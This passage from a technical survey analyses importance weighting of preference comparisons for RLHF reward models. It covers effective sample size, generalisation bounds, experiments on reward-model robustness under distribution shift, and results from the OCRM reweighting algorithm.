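For a given prompt, write $s$ for the mean of $w(y)^2$ over the reference policy's responses. When the two responses in a pair are independent, the mean of a product is the product of the means, so the mean squared pair weight is

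$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)^2\,w(y')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(y')^2\big] = s^2.$$

For mixed pairs, expanding the square of $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$ and averaging gives $(1+s)/2$. In the long-answer example the ratio is 1.8 or 0.2, equally often, so $s = (3.24+0.04)/2 = 1.64$. The table compares the weights in that example and in a second case, explained below, that starts from the 278,496 comparisons in Ackermann and colleagues' dataset.

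| Weight | Mean square | Effective share, long-answer example | Effective comparisons out of 278,496, log-normal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response ratio, $w(y)$ | $s$ | 61% | 5,100 |
| Mixed pair, $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$ | $(1+s)/2$ | 76% | 10,000 |
| Two current responses, $w(y)\,w(y')$ | $s^2$ | 37% | 93 |

The weight $w(y)$ is the fixed-order version of the mixed-pair weight. Both give the same average loss, so a developer who averages over the two orders gets 76% instead of 61% without collecting more data.

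The last column assumes that the logarithm of the response ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is plausible because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. For the ratios to average 1, their logarithms must have a mean of −2, so $s = e^4$, or about 55. Squaring $s$ for the pair gives $e^8$, or about 2,981, which leaves the equivalent of 93 comparisons. Under this approximation, having people label 93 new pairs from the current policy would give the same precision as reweighting the whole dataset.

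In this model the KL divergence between the current and reference policies is half the variance of the log-ratio, so here it is 2 nats. The effective share is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for one ratio and $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for the product. At a divergence of 3.1 nats, the product leaves one effective comparison out of 278,496. Ackermann and colleagues plot the divergence in some of their runs on an axis extending to 80, so it is clear why they did not use the full weights.

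The earlier prompt weights of 0.5 for summaries and 3 for code also halve the effective sample, because their mean square is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2. If the policy has also moved as in the long-answer example, by the same amount on both kinds of prompt, the mean squares multiply to 2 × 2.69 ≈ 5.4, and the effective sample falls to 19% of the actual one.

If the policy has moved further on some prompts than on others, the effective share for pairs is smaller than the square of the share for single responses. Suppose $s$ is 1 for half the prompts and 3 for the rest. The ratio for a single response then has a mean square of 2 and an effective share of 50%. The product of two such ratios has a mean square of (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and an effective share of 20%, whereas squaring 50% would give 25%.

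### Where the approximation fails

Elvira and colleagues argue that the effective sample size formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to call it even a reasonable approximation. Their strongest criticism is that its value never exceeds $n$, although $n$ weighted examples can give a more precise estimate than $n$ new examples from the target distribution. The formula also doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated, even though the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another.

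In the long-answer example, suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer long answers to short ones. All pairs with one long and one short answer have the same weight, 0.36, so the weighted estimate equals the unweighted one. These pairs make up 50% of the old data but would make up only 18% of new pairs from the current policy. For this question, 100 old comparisons are therefore as informative as about 278 new ones, although the formula gives 37. Pairs of two long answers make up 25% of the old data and would make up 81% of the new, so for a question about them, 100 old comparisons are only as informative as about 31 new ones.

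In practice, developers compute the effective sample size from the weights in their data, as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Elvira and colleagues point out that this figure never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. It also doesn't account for responses that never entered the data. In the earlier example of answers in verse, if every pair in the data has a weight of 0.49, the formula gives an effective sample size of 100% of the data, although about half of the current policy's pairs have no counterpart there.

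### A guarantee for the weighted reward model

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how much a weighted reward model loses by learning from a finite dataset. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss, on independent pairs from the current policy, of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\theta_\pi$ be the parameters that minimize it, and $\hat\theta_w$ the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on $n$ independent comparisons from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the loss on a comparison never exceeds a constant $C$ and that the pair weight lies between 0 and a constant $W$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

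$$L_\pi(\hat\theta_w) - L_\pi(\theta_\pi) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal F) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The left side is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the fitted model is than the best one in its class. The set $\mathcal F$ contains all the functions that the model class can produce for the gap between two scores. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal F)$ measures how well those functions can match random plus and minus signs on $n$ comparisons. A class that can match them well has high complexity and needs more data. The square-root term accounts for the chance that the $n$ comparisons are unrepresentative.

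The constant $W$ multiplies the complexity because the Bradley-Terry loss changes by at most 1 when the score gap changes by 1, and a weight can make that change up to $W$ times larger. $W$ also multiplies the square-root term because one comparison can change the average loss by up to $WC/n$ instead of $C/n$.

If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2 and the largest possible loss is 2.13. With 278,496 comparisons and $\delta$ = 5%, the square-root term is about $0.011\,W$. In the long-answer example, $W$ is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, so the term is 0.035. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. The square-root term exceeds that once $W$ passes about 63, and the theorem then guarantees nothing useful. $W$ reaches 64 when the ratio for each response is 8, and a 40-token response reaches that ratio if the current policy makes each token 5.3%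 more probable.

If no response ratio exceeds $M$, the pair product can be as large as $M^2$, so $M$ enters the theorem squared. The square-root term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so keeping it constant requires a number of comparisons proportional to $M^4$, or 16 times as many when $M$ doubles. The proof works for any correct weight between 0 and $W$, so it also covers mixed pairs, whose weight never exceeds $M$. For them, doubling $M$ requires only 4 times as many comparisons.

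For a language model, the true maximum is far too large to be useful. If each token of a 48-token summary could become up to twice as probable, $M$ would be about 280 trillion. Other theory replaces the maximum with an average. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives guarantees for unbounded weights whose mean square is finite. For independent pairs, that mean square is again $s^2$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that much existing work assumes either that the ratios are bounded or that they are unbounded but known exactly. Response ratios can be known exactly, but developers usually have to estimate prompt ratios.

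When the ratios have a long tail, weighted training can converge faster even if unweighted training would eventually find the right answer. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows this for kernel methods, the flexible family that Gogolashvili and colleagues also examined. When only the mean square of the ratio is bounded, an unweighted fit still converges to the truth, but more slowly than the best possible method. A weighted fit reaches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

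### What the guarantee leaves out

With unlimited comparisons, both terms in Ackermann and colleagues' bound go to zero for models with a fixed number of bounded parameters. The weighted model's loss then converges to the loss of the best Bradley-Terry fit on the current policy's pairs. This doesn't establish how good that best fit is, or how accurate the model is on pairs the current policy rarely produces. The best fit also changes whenever the policy does. Ackermann and colleagues say that retraining the reward model after every update would be computationally infeasible, and that their correction does not guarantee an optimal policy.

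The theorem also doesn't fully cover the algorithm, because its proof treats the current policy as fixed before labelers make the comparisons. In the algorithm, the comparisons train the first reward model, that model trains the policy, and the policy then determines the weights on the same comparisons. Replacing one comparison would therefore change the weights on all the others, which the proof doesn't account for. A developer could fix this by splitting the comparisons and using a separate part for each round of reward modeling, but each round would then have fewer comparisons.

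### Does unweighted training keep an excess loss?

Ackermann and colleagues also argue that an unweighted reward model stays worse on the current policy's pairs however much data it has. Let $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the best parameters for pairs from the reference policy, where the average loss is $L_{\text{ref}}$. With unlimited data, unweighted training finds $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and its excess loss satisfies

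$$L_\pi(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - L_\pi(\theta_\pi) \le \big[L_\pi(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big] + \big[L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_\pi) - L_\pi(\theta_\pi)\big].$$

Either bracket can be negative, although they state that both are positive whenever the two policies differ, because of how the minimizers are defined. Each minimizer is the best model for one set of pairs, but each bracket compares the loss of a single model on two sets of pairs. The bracket with $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is negative if that model has a lower loss on the current policy's pairs than on the reference policy's. The bracket with $\theta_\pi$ is negative if its model has a higher loss on the current policy's pairs.

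Suppose people prefer a long answer to a short one 90% of the time and choose at random between answers of equal length, and the reward model can represent this exactly. Then $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_\pi$ are the same, and the excess loss is zero. The loss is 0.33 on pairs with one long and one short answer and 0.69 on the others. It averages 0.51 on pairs from the reference policy, which gives long answers 50% of the time, and 0.63 on pairs from the current policy, which gives them 90% of the time. The brackets are +0.12 and −0.12. If the policy had moved from 90% long answers to 50% instead, the signs would be reversed and the excess loss would still be zero.

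The sum of the brackets is an upper bound on the excess loss, so it can't be negative. But a positive sum doesn't prove that the excess loss is above zero.

Ackermann and colleagues make a simpler argument earlier in the paper, and it holds. By definition, no model in the class has a lower loss on the current policy's pairs than $\theta_\pi$, so $L_\pi(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi)$. The inequality is strict unless $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is also a best fit for the current policy's pairs, as it is when the reward model is well specified. When it is strict, more data of the same kind cannot remove the gap.

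In the example with four responses and a single feature, changing the pairing rule moved the best $\theta$ from 0.52 to −0.45. On the new pairs, the old fit has a loss of 1.02 and the new fit 0.61, so the excess loss is 0.41. The two brackets are 0.37 and 0.19, and their sum of 0.56 overstates the excess. With 1,000 comparisons and the correct pair weights, sampling noise would add only about 0.004 to the new fit's expected loss, so weighting is clearly worthwhile.

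That example uses a one-parameter model that is badly wrong by design. If a reward model had thousands of parameters and were only slightly misspecified, the noise from having only 93 effective comparisons could easily add more excess loss than the weights remove.

### Errors on single responses

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study how wrong a trained reward model can be about the current policy's average reward, without reweighting anything. In their analysis, the distribution that shifts is over single responses together with their prompts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

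Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's score minus the true reward. The error in the current policy's average reward is the average of $e$ over its responses, which equals the average of $w\,e$ over the training responses, where $w$ is the prompt ratio times the response ratio. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

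Tang and colleagues call the factor with $w$ the chi-squared coverage coefficient, because the mean of $w^2$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. The same mean determines the effective sample size, so a shift that reduces the effective sample to a quarter of its actual size can double the reward model's typical error. The coefficient is $\sqrt{1.64}$, or 1.28, in the long-answer example. With the log-normal ratios, the coefficient is 7.4, so a typical training error of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.74 in the average reward, which is most of the scale.

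They also prove that the coefficient is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. The policy factor comes from the prompt on which the policy has moved furthest. In the earlier example, the shift from summaries to code has a prompt factor of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, slightly larger than the 1.28 from the change in the policy. Comparing the two factors helps a developer see which shift is more dangerous and decide whether to collect comparisons on new prompts or with new responses.

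### What is lost when the labels are comparisons

The bound requires the reward model's error on each single response, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge comparisons typically don't reveal. One reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every score for a prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) contrasts this with training on ratings, where a regression loss penalizes a reward model whose average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. With comparisons, adding 0.5 to every score for one prompt could therefore add a large error to the bound without changing any predicted preference.

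The same constant doesn't affect the policy's gain over the reference policy, so the bound can be rewritten for pairs. The previous section expressed the gain as an average over independent reference pairs. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to that formula gives, for a fixed prompt,

$$\big|\text{error in the gain}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{s-1}{2}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e(y)-e(y'))^2\big]}.$$

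The only reward model errors in this bound are errors in the gaps between scores, and the coefficient is zero before the policy moves. If the reward model overrates every long answer by 2 points, the gap is wrong by 2 in half of the reference pairs, so the root-mean-square error is 1.41. With $s = 1.64$ the coefficient is 0.57 and the bound is 0.57 × 1.41 = 0.80, which equals the error in the gain found earlier. Although the data are pairs, the coefficient contains $s$ rather than $s^2$ because the gain is a difference between two averages over single responses.

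The Bradley-Terry loss is also less sensitive to errors in large reward gaps, as the previous section explained. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared error in a gap is at most about 10 times the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss of the true preferences. If gaps can be as large as 5, the factor is about 300. A low loss on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model gets large gaps right, and a policy will exploit any gaps the model exaggerates.

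### Weights that contain the reward

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how weighting affects the reward that the final policy earns, in a setting simple enough for exact mathematics. A vector of $d$ random numbers represents a prompt and response together, and the true reward depends only on the vector's position along one hidden direction. Each label is the true reward plus bounded noise, so the data contain no comparisons. A two-layer neural network must learn the hidden direction and then the shape of the reward curve.

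The weights come from the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, so they are proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Because the true reward $r$ is unknown, Higuchi and colleagues study two substitutes for it in the exponent, the observed label and the score of a fixed, imperfect reward model.

Label weights can help the network find the hidden direction, a benefit separate from correcting a distribution. Suppose the reward at position $z$ along that direction is $-(z^4-6z^2+3)$, which peaks at two points either side of zero. This curve has no linear or quadratic component that the network could detect early in training, but exponential weighting creates a quadratic one. By their theorem, the number of examples needed to begin finding the direction then grows roughly like $d$, rather than $d^3$ as in the corresponding theory without weights. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, $d =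 1{,}000$ would require thousands of examples with weights and billions without.

Once the network has found the direction, weighting requires more data as $\beta$ falls and the policy concentrates on high rewards. For a reward curve with a rounded peak, the sampling part of the label-weighted bound grows like $\beta^{-1.375}$ and shrinks like the fourth root of the number of examples. Halving $\beta$ would take about 45 times as many examples to keep that part constant, even before counting a coverage factor that also depends on $\beta$. With weights from the imperfect model, the number of examples needed also depends on how many dimensions the network's features span. Halving $\beta$ would then take about 64 times as many examples for 2 dimensions and 16,000 times as many for 10. These figures come from upper limits on the error, so the actual increases could be much lower. Higuchi and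 colleagues attribute the extra data requirement to weights that concentrate on a narrow region where the imperfect model gives high scores.

Neither kind of weight carries over directly to comparisons. A comparison has a winner but no numerical label to put in the exponent. In the regression setting, label weights favor examples with positive noise, which raises every fitted reward by the same constant and so leaves the policy unchanged. Weighting a comparison by its winner's ratio adds $\log w(y)$ to the learned score. This term differs between responses, so it changes the policy.

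Comparison data could be weighted using scores from a reward model, but each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which would go into the exponent of the weight $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, adding 0.1 to every score for one prompt multiplies the weight of each of its responses by 7.4. Multiplying the weights of both responses in a pair then gives that prompt 55 times as much influence, regardless of how often it occurs. Adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't affect Higuchi and colleagues' theory, but adding a different constant for each prompt does. Ratios of the two language models' probabilities avoid the problem, because each model's probabilities sum to 1 for every prompt.

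## Tests that shift prompts and responses separately

The error bounds cap a reward model's error on new prompts and responses but don't predict how large that error will be. Several research groups have measured it by training a reward model once, without weighting the training comparisons, and testing it on comparisons with new prompts, new responses or both.

### Translated prompts and translated summaries

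In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They used summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, which the model had also been trained on. They used software to translate the prompt, both summaries or all three texts into French, German or Spanish, and kept each comparison's original label. The table gives averages over the three languages.

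| Prompt | Both summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 65 right, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

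Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts, and these figures vary by little more than a point between languages. Translated summaries also made the model more overconfident, while translated prompts slightly improved its calibration.

The pairs were the same throughout, so the pairing rule did not change, but the labels may not all still be correct after translation. Translating the summaries can remove the difference in fluency or detail that made a labeler prefer one of them, and then even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy. A bad translation of the prompt affects the labels less, because both summaries share the prompt. Some of the extra loss from translating summaries may therefore come from labels that no longer match the translated text.

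LeVine and colleagues also damaged the English text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Damaging the summaries again reduced accuracy faster than damaging the prompts. Under light damage to the summaries, accuracy fell before confidence did, so calibration got worse. Under heavy damage, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. Translation had about the same effect as damaging each word with 15% probability. The researchers doubt that the original labels still apply to heavily damaged text. If both summaries are gibberish, neither is better, and a reward model that predicts 50% is right.

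Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than expected. The model may be robust to new prompts, or it may hardly use the prompt at all. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes a failure of the second kind, in which the gap between two scores depends too much on the responses and the reward model does badly on new combinations of prompt and response. A model that preferred fluent summaries regardless of the prompt would lose no accuracy when the prompts were scrambled, but it also wouldn't penalize a fluent summary of the wrong post. A small drop in accuracy under a prompt shift is therefore weak evidence that the reward model judges responses to new prompts well.

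Another test checked whether a reward model's scores can be used to detect shifted comparisons. The measure was $-\log\big(e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}\big)$, which is high when both scores are low. When one shifted comparison was set against one ordinary comparison, the shifted one had the higher value 73% of the time for translated summaries, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated (chance is 50%). Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores changes this measure but not the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer could not rely on it to behave the same way in another reward model.

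### News articles and answers from newer models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models, the kind with a separate output for the score, with the reward that a DPO policy implies. The implicit reward of a response is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

so it is high for responses that DPO has made more probable.

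For a prompt shift, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labelers had judged. For a response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot comparisons labeled by GPT-4. They then generated new responses to its validation prompts with two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one instruction-tuned and one further trained with several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labeled the new pairs using the original protocol. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one under both shifts.

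The labeling rule stayed the same or nearly the same in both tests, but the kinds of pairs changed. UltraFeedback draws four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models, so its pairs usually come from two different models, while each new test set contains responses from a single model. Two answers from one model are likely to be closer in quality, which by itself lowers accuracy. The news test has a milder version of this problem. Some summaries in the Reddit pairs were written by the original posters, and news articles have no such summaries, so the news pairs lacked at least one source.

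The choice of reward model also affected later training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO policy that had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on a test of instruction following. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using a reward model to pick the preferred responses. This raised the win rate to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

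Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the shifts more carefully in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback comparisons and built four test sets by combining training or unseen prompts with responses from the original 17 models or from four others. One gold reward model labeled all the training and test pairs, so the labeling rule stayed the same. Pairs came from several models in training and in every test set, although the four new models may be closer to one another in quality than the 17 were.

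For the three shifted sets, the researchers plot Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a reward model orders the same way as the gold model minus the share it orders the opposite way. A τ of 0.5 means that the two agree on 75% of pairs. Across four reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and five training losses, τ is roughly 0.55 to 0.73 for new prompts, 0.45 to 0.63 for new response models, and 0.43 to 0.63 for both together. New response models did more harm than new prompts, as in the translation test. But the new prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the right prompt weight is close to 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reward models would cope with a real change in what users ask.

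Hong and colleagues found that a small change to the loss improved results on all four test sets without reweighting. The change adds a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch, which discourages extreme scores. Another remedy of this kind is to train a model to treat paraphrases consistently. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on transformed inputs, reports that this also made a model more robust to transformations quite unlike paraphrasing.

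### Rewording the answers

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison of explicit and implicit reward models with six newer language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. To shift only the responses, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every response or translate it into French or Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code, and ran the experiment in reverse by training on mathematics. The table gives average accuracies.

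| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, unseen | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same, responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset, unseen | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

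Rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points. As in the earlier translation test, the pairs kept their original labels, which are still correct only if the rewording preserved the difference in quality. The move to mathematics and code changed everything at once, including the labeling rule, which went from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback to mostly correctness in mathematics. The implicit models did better than the explicit ones after this move, so the 2024 finding that explicit reward models perform better under distribution shift doesn't hold for every kind of shift.

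Explicit and implicit reward models respond differently to new wording because they compute scores differently. An explicit model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response, and a paraphrase usually has a similar representation. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Training that makes one way of agreeing more probable can make another less probable, since the probabilities must add up to 1. In a small test with four handwritten answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, both kinds of model learned to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time.

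Razin and colleagues also prove that, when each response is a single token and training adjusts only the final layer, an implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs in which neither token appears in any training comparison. Each comparison changes only the parameters for its own two tokens, so the score gap between two unseen tokens stays at zero. Weighting the comparisons could not improve on 50%, because weights would only make the changes to the tokens in those comparisons larger or smaller.

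The theorem also covers explicit reward models that can get every training comparison right. With enough training, such a model converges to the direction that separates winners from losers by the widest margin. The comparisons closest to the boundary determine this direction, and giving one of them ten times the weight doesn't change it. Any positive weights would therefore eventually lose their effect, as in the experiments by Byrd and Lipton that Gogolashvili and colleagues cite. Weights may still matter in practice, because real preference data contain contradictory labels and developers often stop after one pass through the data, as Lin and colleagues did for their explicit models.

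### A frozen reward during reinforcement learning

Translation and new response models only imitate the shift that reinforcement learning causes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures that shift directly for a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key, so the labeling rule stayed fixed.

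The gap between the reward and the true accuracy stayed flat during training, and the average reward never rose above the accuracy, so the response shift did little harm here. But the training method learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and in some groups of answers the reward gave the policy almost no usable signal. A reward can be well calibrated over thousands of answers to different prompts and still help little in choosing between two answers to one prompt.

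### When the whole dataset changes

Researchers often test shift by training a reward model on one public preference dataset and evaluating it on another. Lin and colleagues trained on three such datasets, with three base models, and tested each resulting model on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the explicit reward models' accuracy fell from 76.6% on their own dataset to 66.3% on the others, and the implicit models' accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

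Such falls exaggerate the damage from distribution shift when the second dataset is simply harder. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations judged by human users. The same model trained on Chatbot Arena scored 74.1% on Chatbot Arena, so the UltraFeedback model did no worse there, though its much larger training set may have made up for the mismatch. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, however, the UltraFeedback model scored 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on that data.

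Throughout *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with a model trained on the target dataset. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels, then labels more comparisons to train a larger model. The setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, with one pair of Llama models and one pair of Qwen models. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in its category.

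They also trained the large models on the original labels. The table shows these results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

In each column, the model trained on that column's dataset did best, by 3.8 to 11.7 points. Over all 24 transfers, including the Qwen models and the harmlessness data, the average shortfall was 5.22 points, with averages of 8.4 for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Some harmlessness shortfalls were negative. For example, a Llama model trained on RAIL, a dataset built on criteria for responsible AI, scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains choices between safer and less safe answers, while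 the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%.

Under standard training, learning from the small model's labels added 1.15 points to the average shortfall. It added 0.23 points when training included a penalty that keeps the large model's internal representations of responses close to their starting point. The penalty did not help every transfer. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that supplied its labels.

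Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs but only 34% of RAIL pairs. Anthropic's labels come from people choosing between two answers, HelpSteer3's from several annotators' graded preferences, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues state that their setting "jointly varies prompt distributions, response styles and sources, and preference-labeling policies", and that they cannot attribute the losses to any one of these. The datasets also pair responses differently, and they don't separate out that effect either. They also dropped pairs with tied scores, which only affects datasets that record scores.

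### How much weights could recover

Perfect weights would make the old comparisons equivalent to a smaller number of comparisons from the target population, still with the old labels. The accuracy of a model trained on the target data is therefore a rough ceiling on what weighting could achieve. If an unweighted model already reaches it, as the UltraFeedback model did on Chatbot Arena, a developer has little reason to reweight. The ceiling is rough because a model trained on other data can exceed it, as in the RAIL result.

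Whether weights would help with a shortfall depends on its cause. Weights can reduce a shortfall caused by misspecification, but not one caused by a changed labeling rule or by training data with no examples of the new kind. If the cause is too few comparisons, weights can make the shortfall worse.

The tests that use comparisons also shift both responses in a pair together, so they leave out pairs in which only one response is shifted. If a reward model overrates all French summaries equally, for example, the errors cancel when both summaries are French, and only a mixed pair would expose them.

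To find out whether weights help, researchers would have to train a second reward model on the same comparisons, but weighted, and compare the two models on target pairs labeled by a single judge.

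## Training runs that reweighted the comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment. They retrained reward models on the same comparisons with a weight on each pair, then trained the policy further with the new models. But they compared the finished policies, which depend on more than the weights, and they flattened the weights until all were close to 1.

### The algorithm

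They call the method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), because the comparisons come from a different policy from the one in training. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers to get the reference policy.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and have a judge choose the better one.
3. Train a reward model on all the comparisons, multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss on each by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$. In the first stage the current policy is the reference policy, so every weight is 1.
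4. Train the policy on the reward model's scores for a fixed number of samples.
5. Compute new weights from the changed policy and repeat steps 3 and 4.

In step 4, most of the runs use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO trains a value network to predict the score a response to a given prompt will get, and it reinforces responses that score higher than predicted. A new reward model makes those predictions out of date, so OCRM resets the value network after each stage.

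OCRM also changes the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF penalizes distance from the reference policy throughout training, but OCRM penalizes distance from the policy at the start of the current stage, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate there.

No stage needs new responses or labels, so the extra computing time is small. Computing the weights took about 10 minutes and retraining the reward model took 42 for a language model with a billion parameters on eight GPUs. A three-stage run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO alone.

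Stages of 100,000 samples gave a higher gold score than shorter ones at the same KL divergence, even though the weights go out of date as the policy moves, which in theory favors short stages. Stages of 10,000 did much worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value network is the cause, because it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset.

### A toy problem with the exact weights

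The only experiment with unflattened weights involves no language. The policy chooses a point in a 3-by-3 square, starting from a normal distribution around the center with a variance of 0.7 in each direction. The true reward is a bumpy surface with about 54 peaks. The reward model is a neural network with four hidden units and about 17 parameters, so it can be accurate on only part of the surface.

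The first reward model ranked pairs of points from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then dropped. When the reward model was retrained every 200,000 samples, each new version was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

This is good evidence that exact pair weights can work when the reward model is badly misspecified. The weights also stay manageable because the problem has only two dimensions. If the policy's variance shrank to a tenth and its center moved by 0.8, the mean squared weight would be about 8.5 for a single point and 73 for a pair, so the effective sample size of a pair-weighted dataset would be about 1.4% of its actual size. The distribution of long text responses can shift far more than that.

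### Results with language models

For the language-model runs, the reference policy generated 278,496 pairs of responses to Reddit posts or chatbot instructions. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled each pair by always choosing the response it scored higher. Finite scores can't give a preference probability of exactly 1, so these labels introduce some misspecification.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the answer supplied with the dataset. The Pythia 1B summarization figures are averages over three seeds, each with its own reference policy and comparisons. All other figures come from single runs.

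| Task and language model | Reference policy | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
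| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

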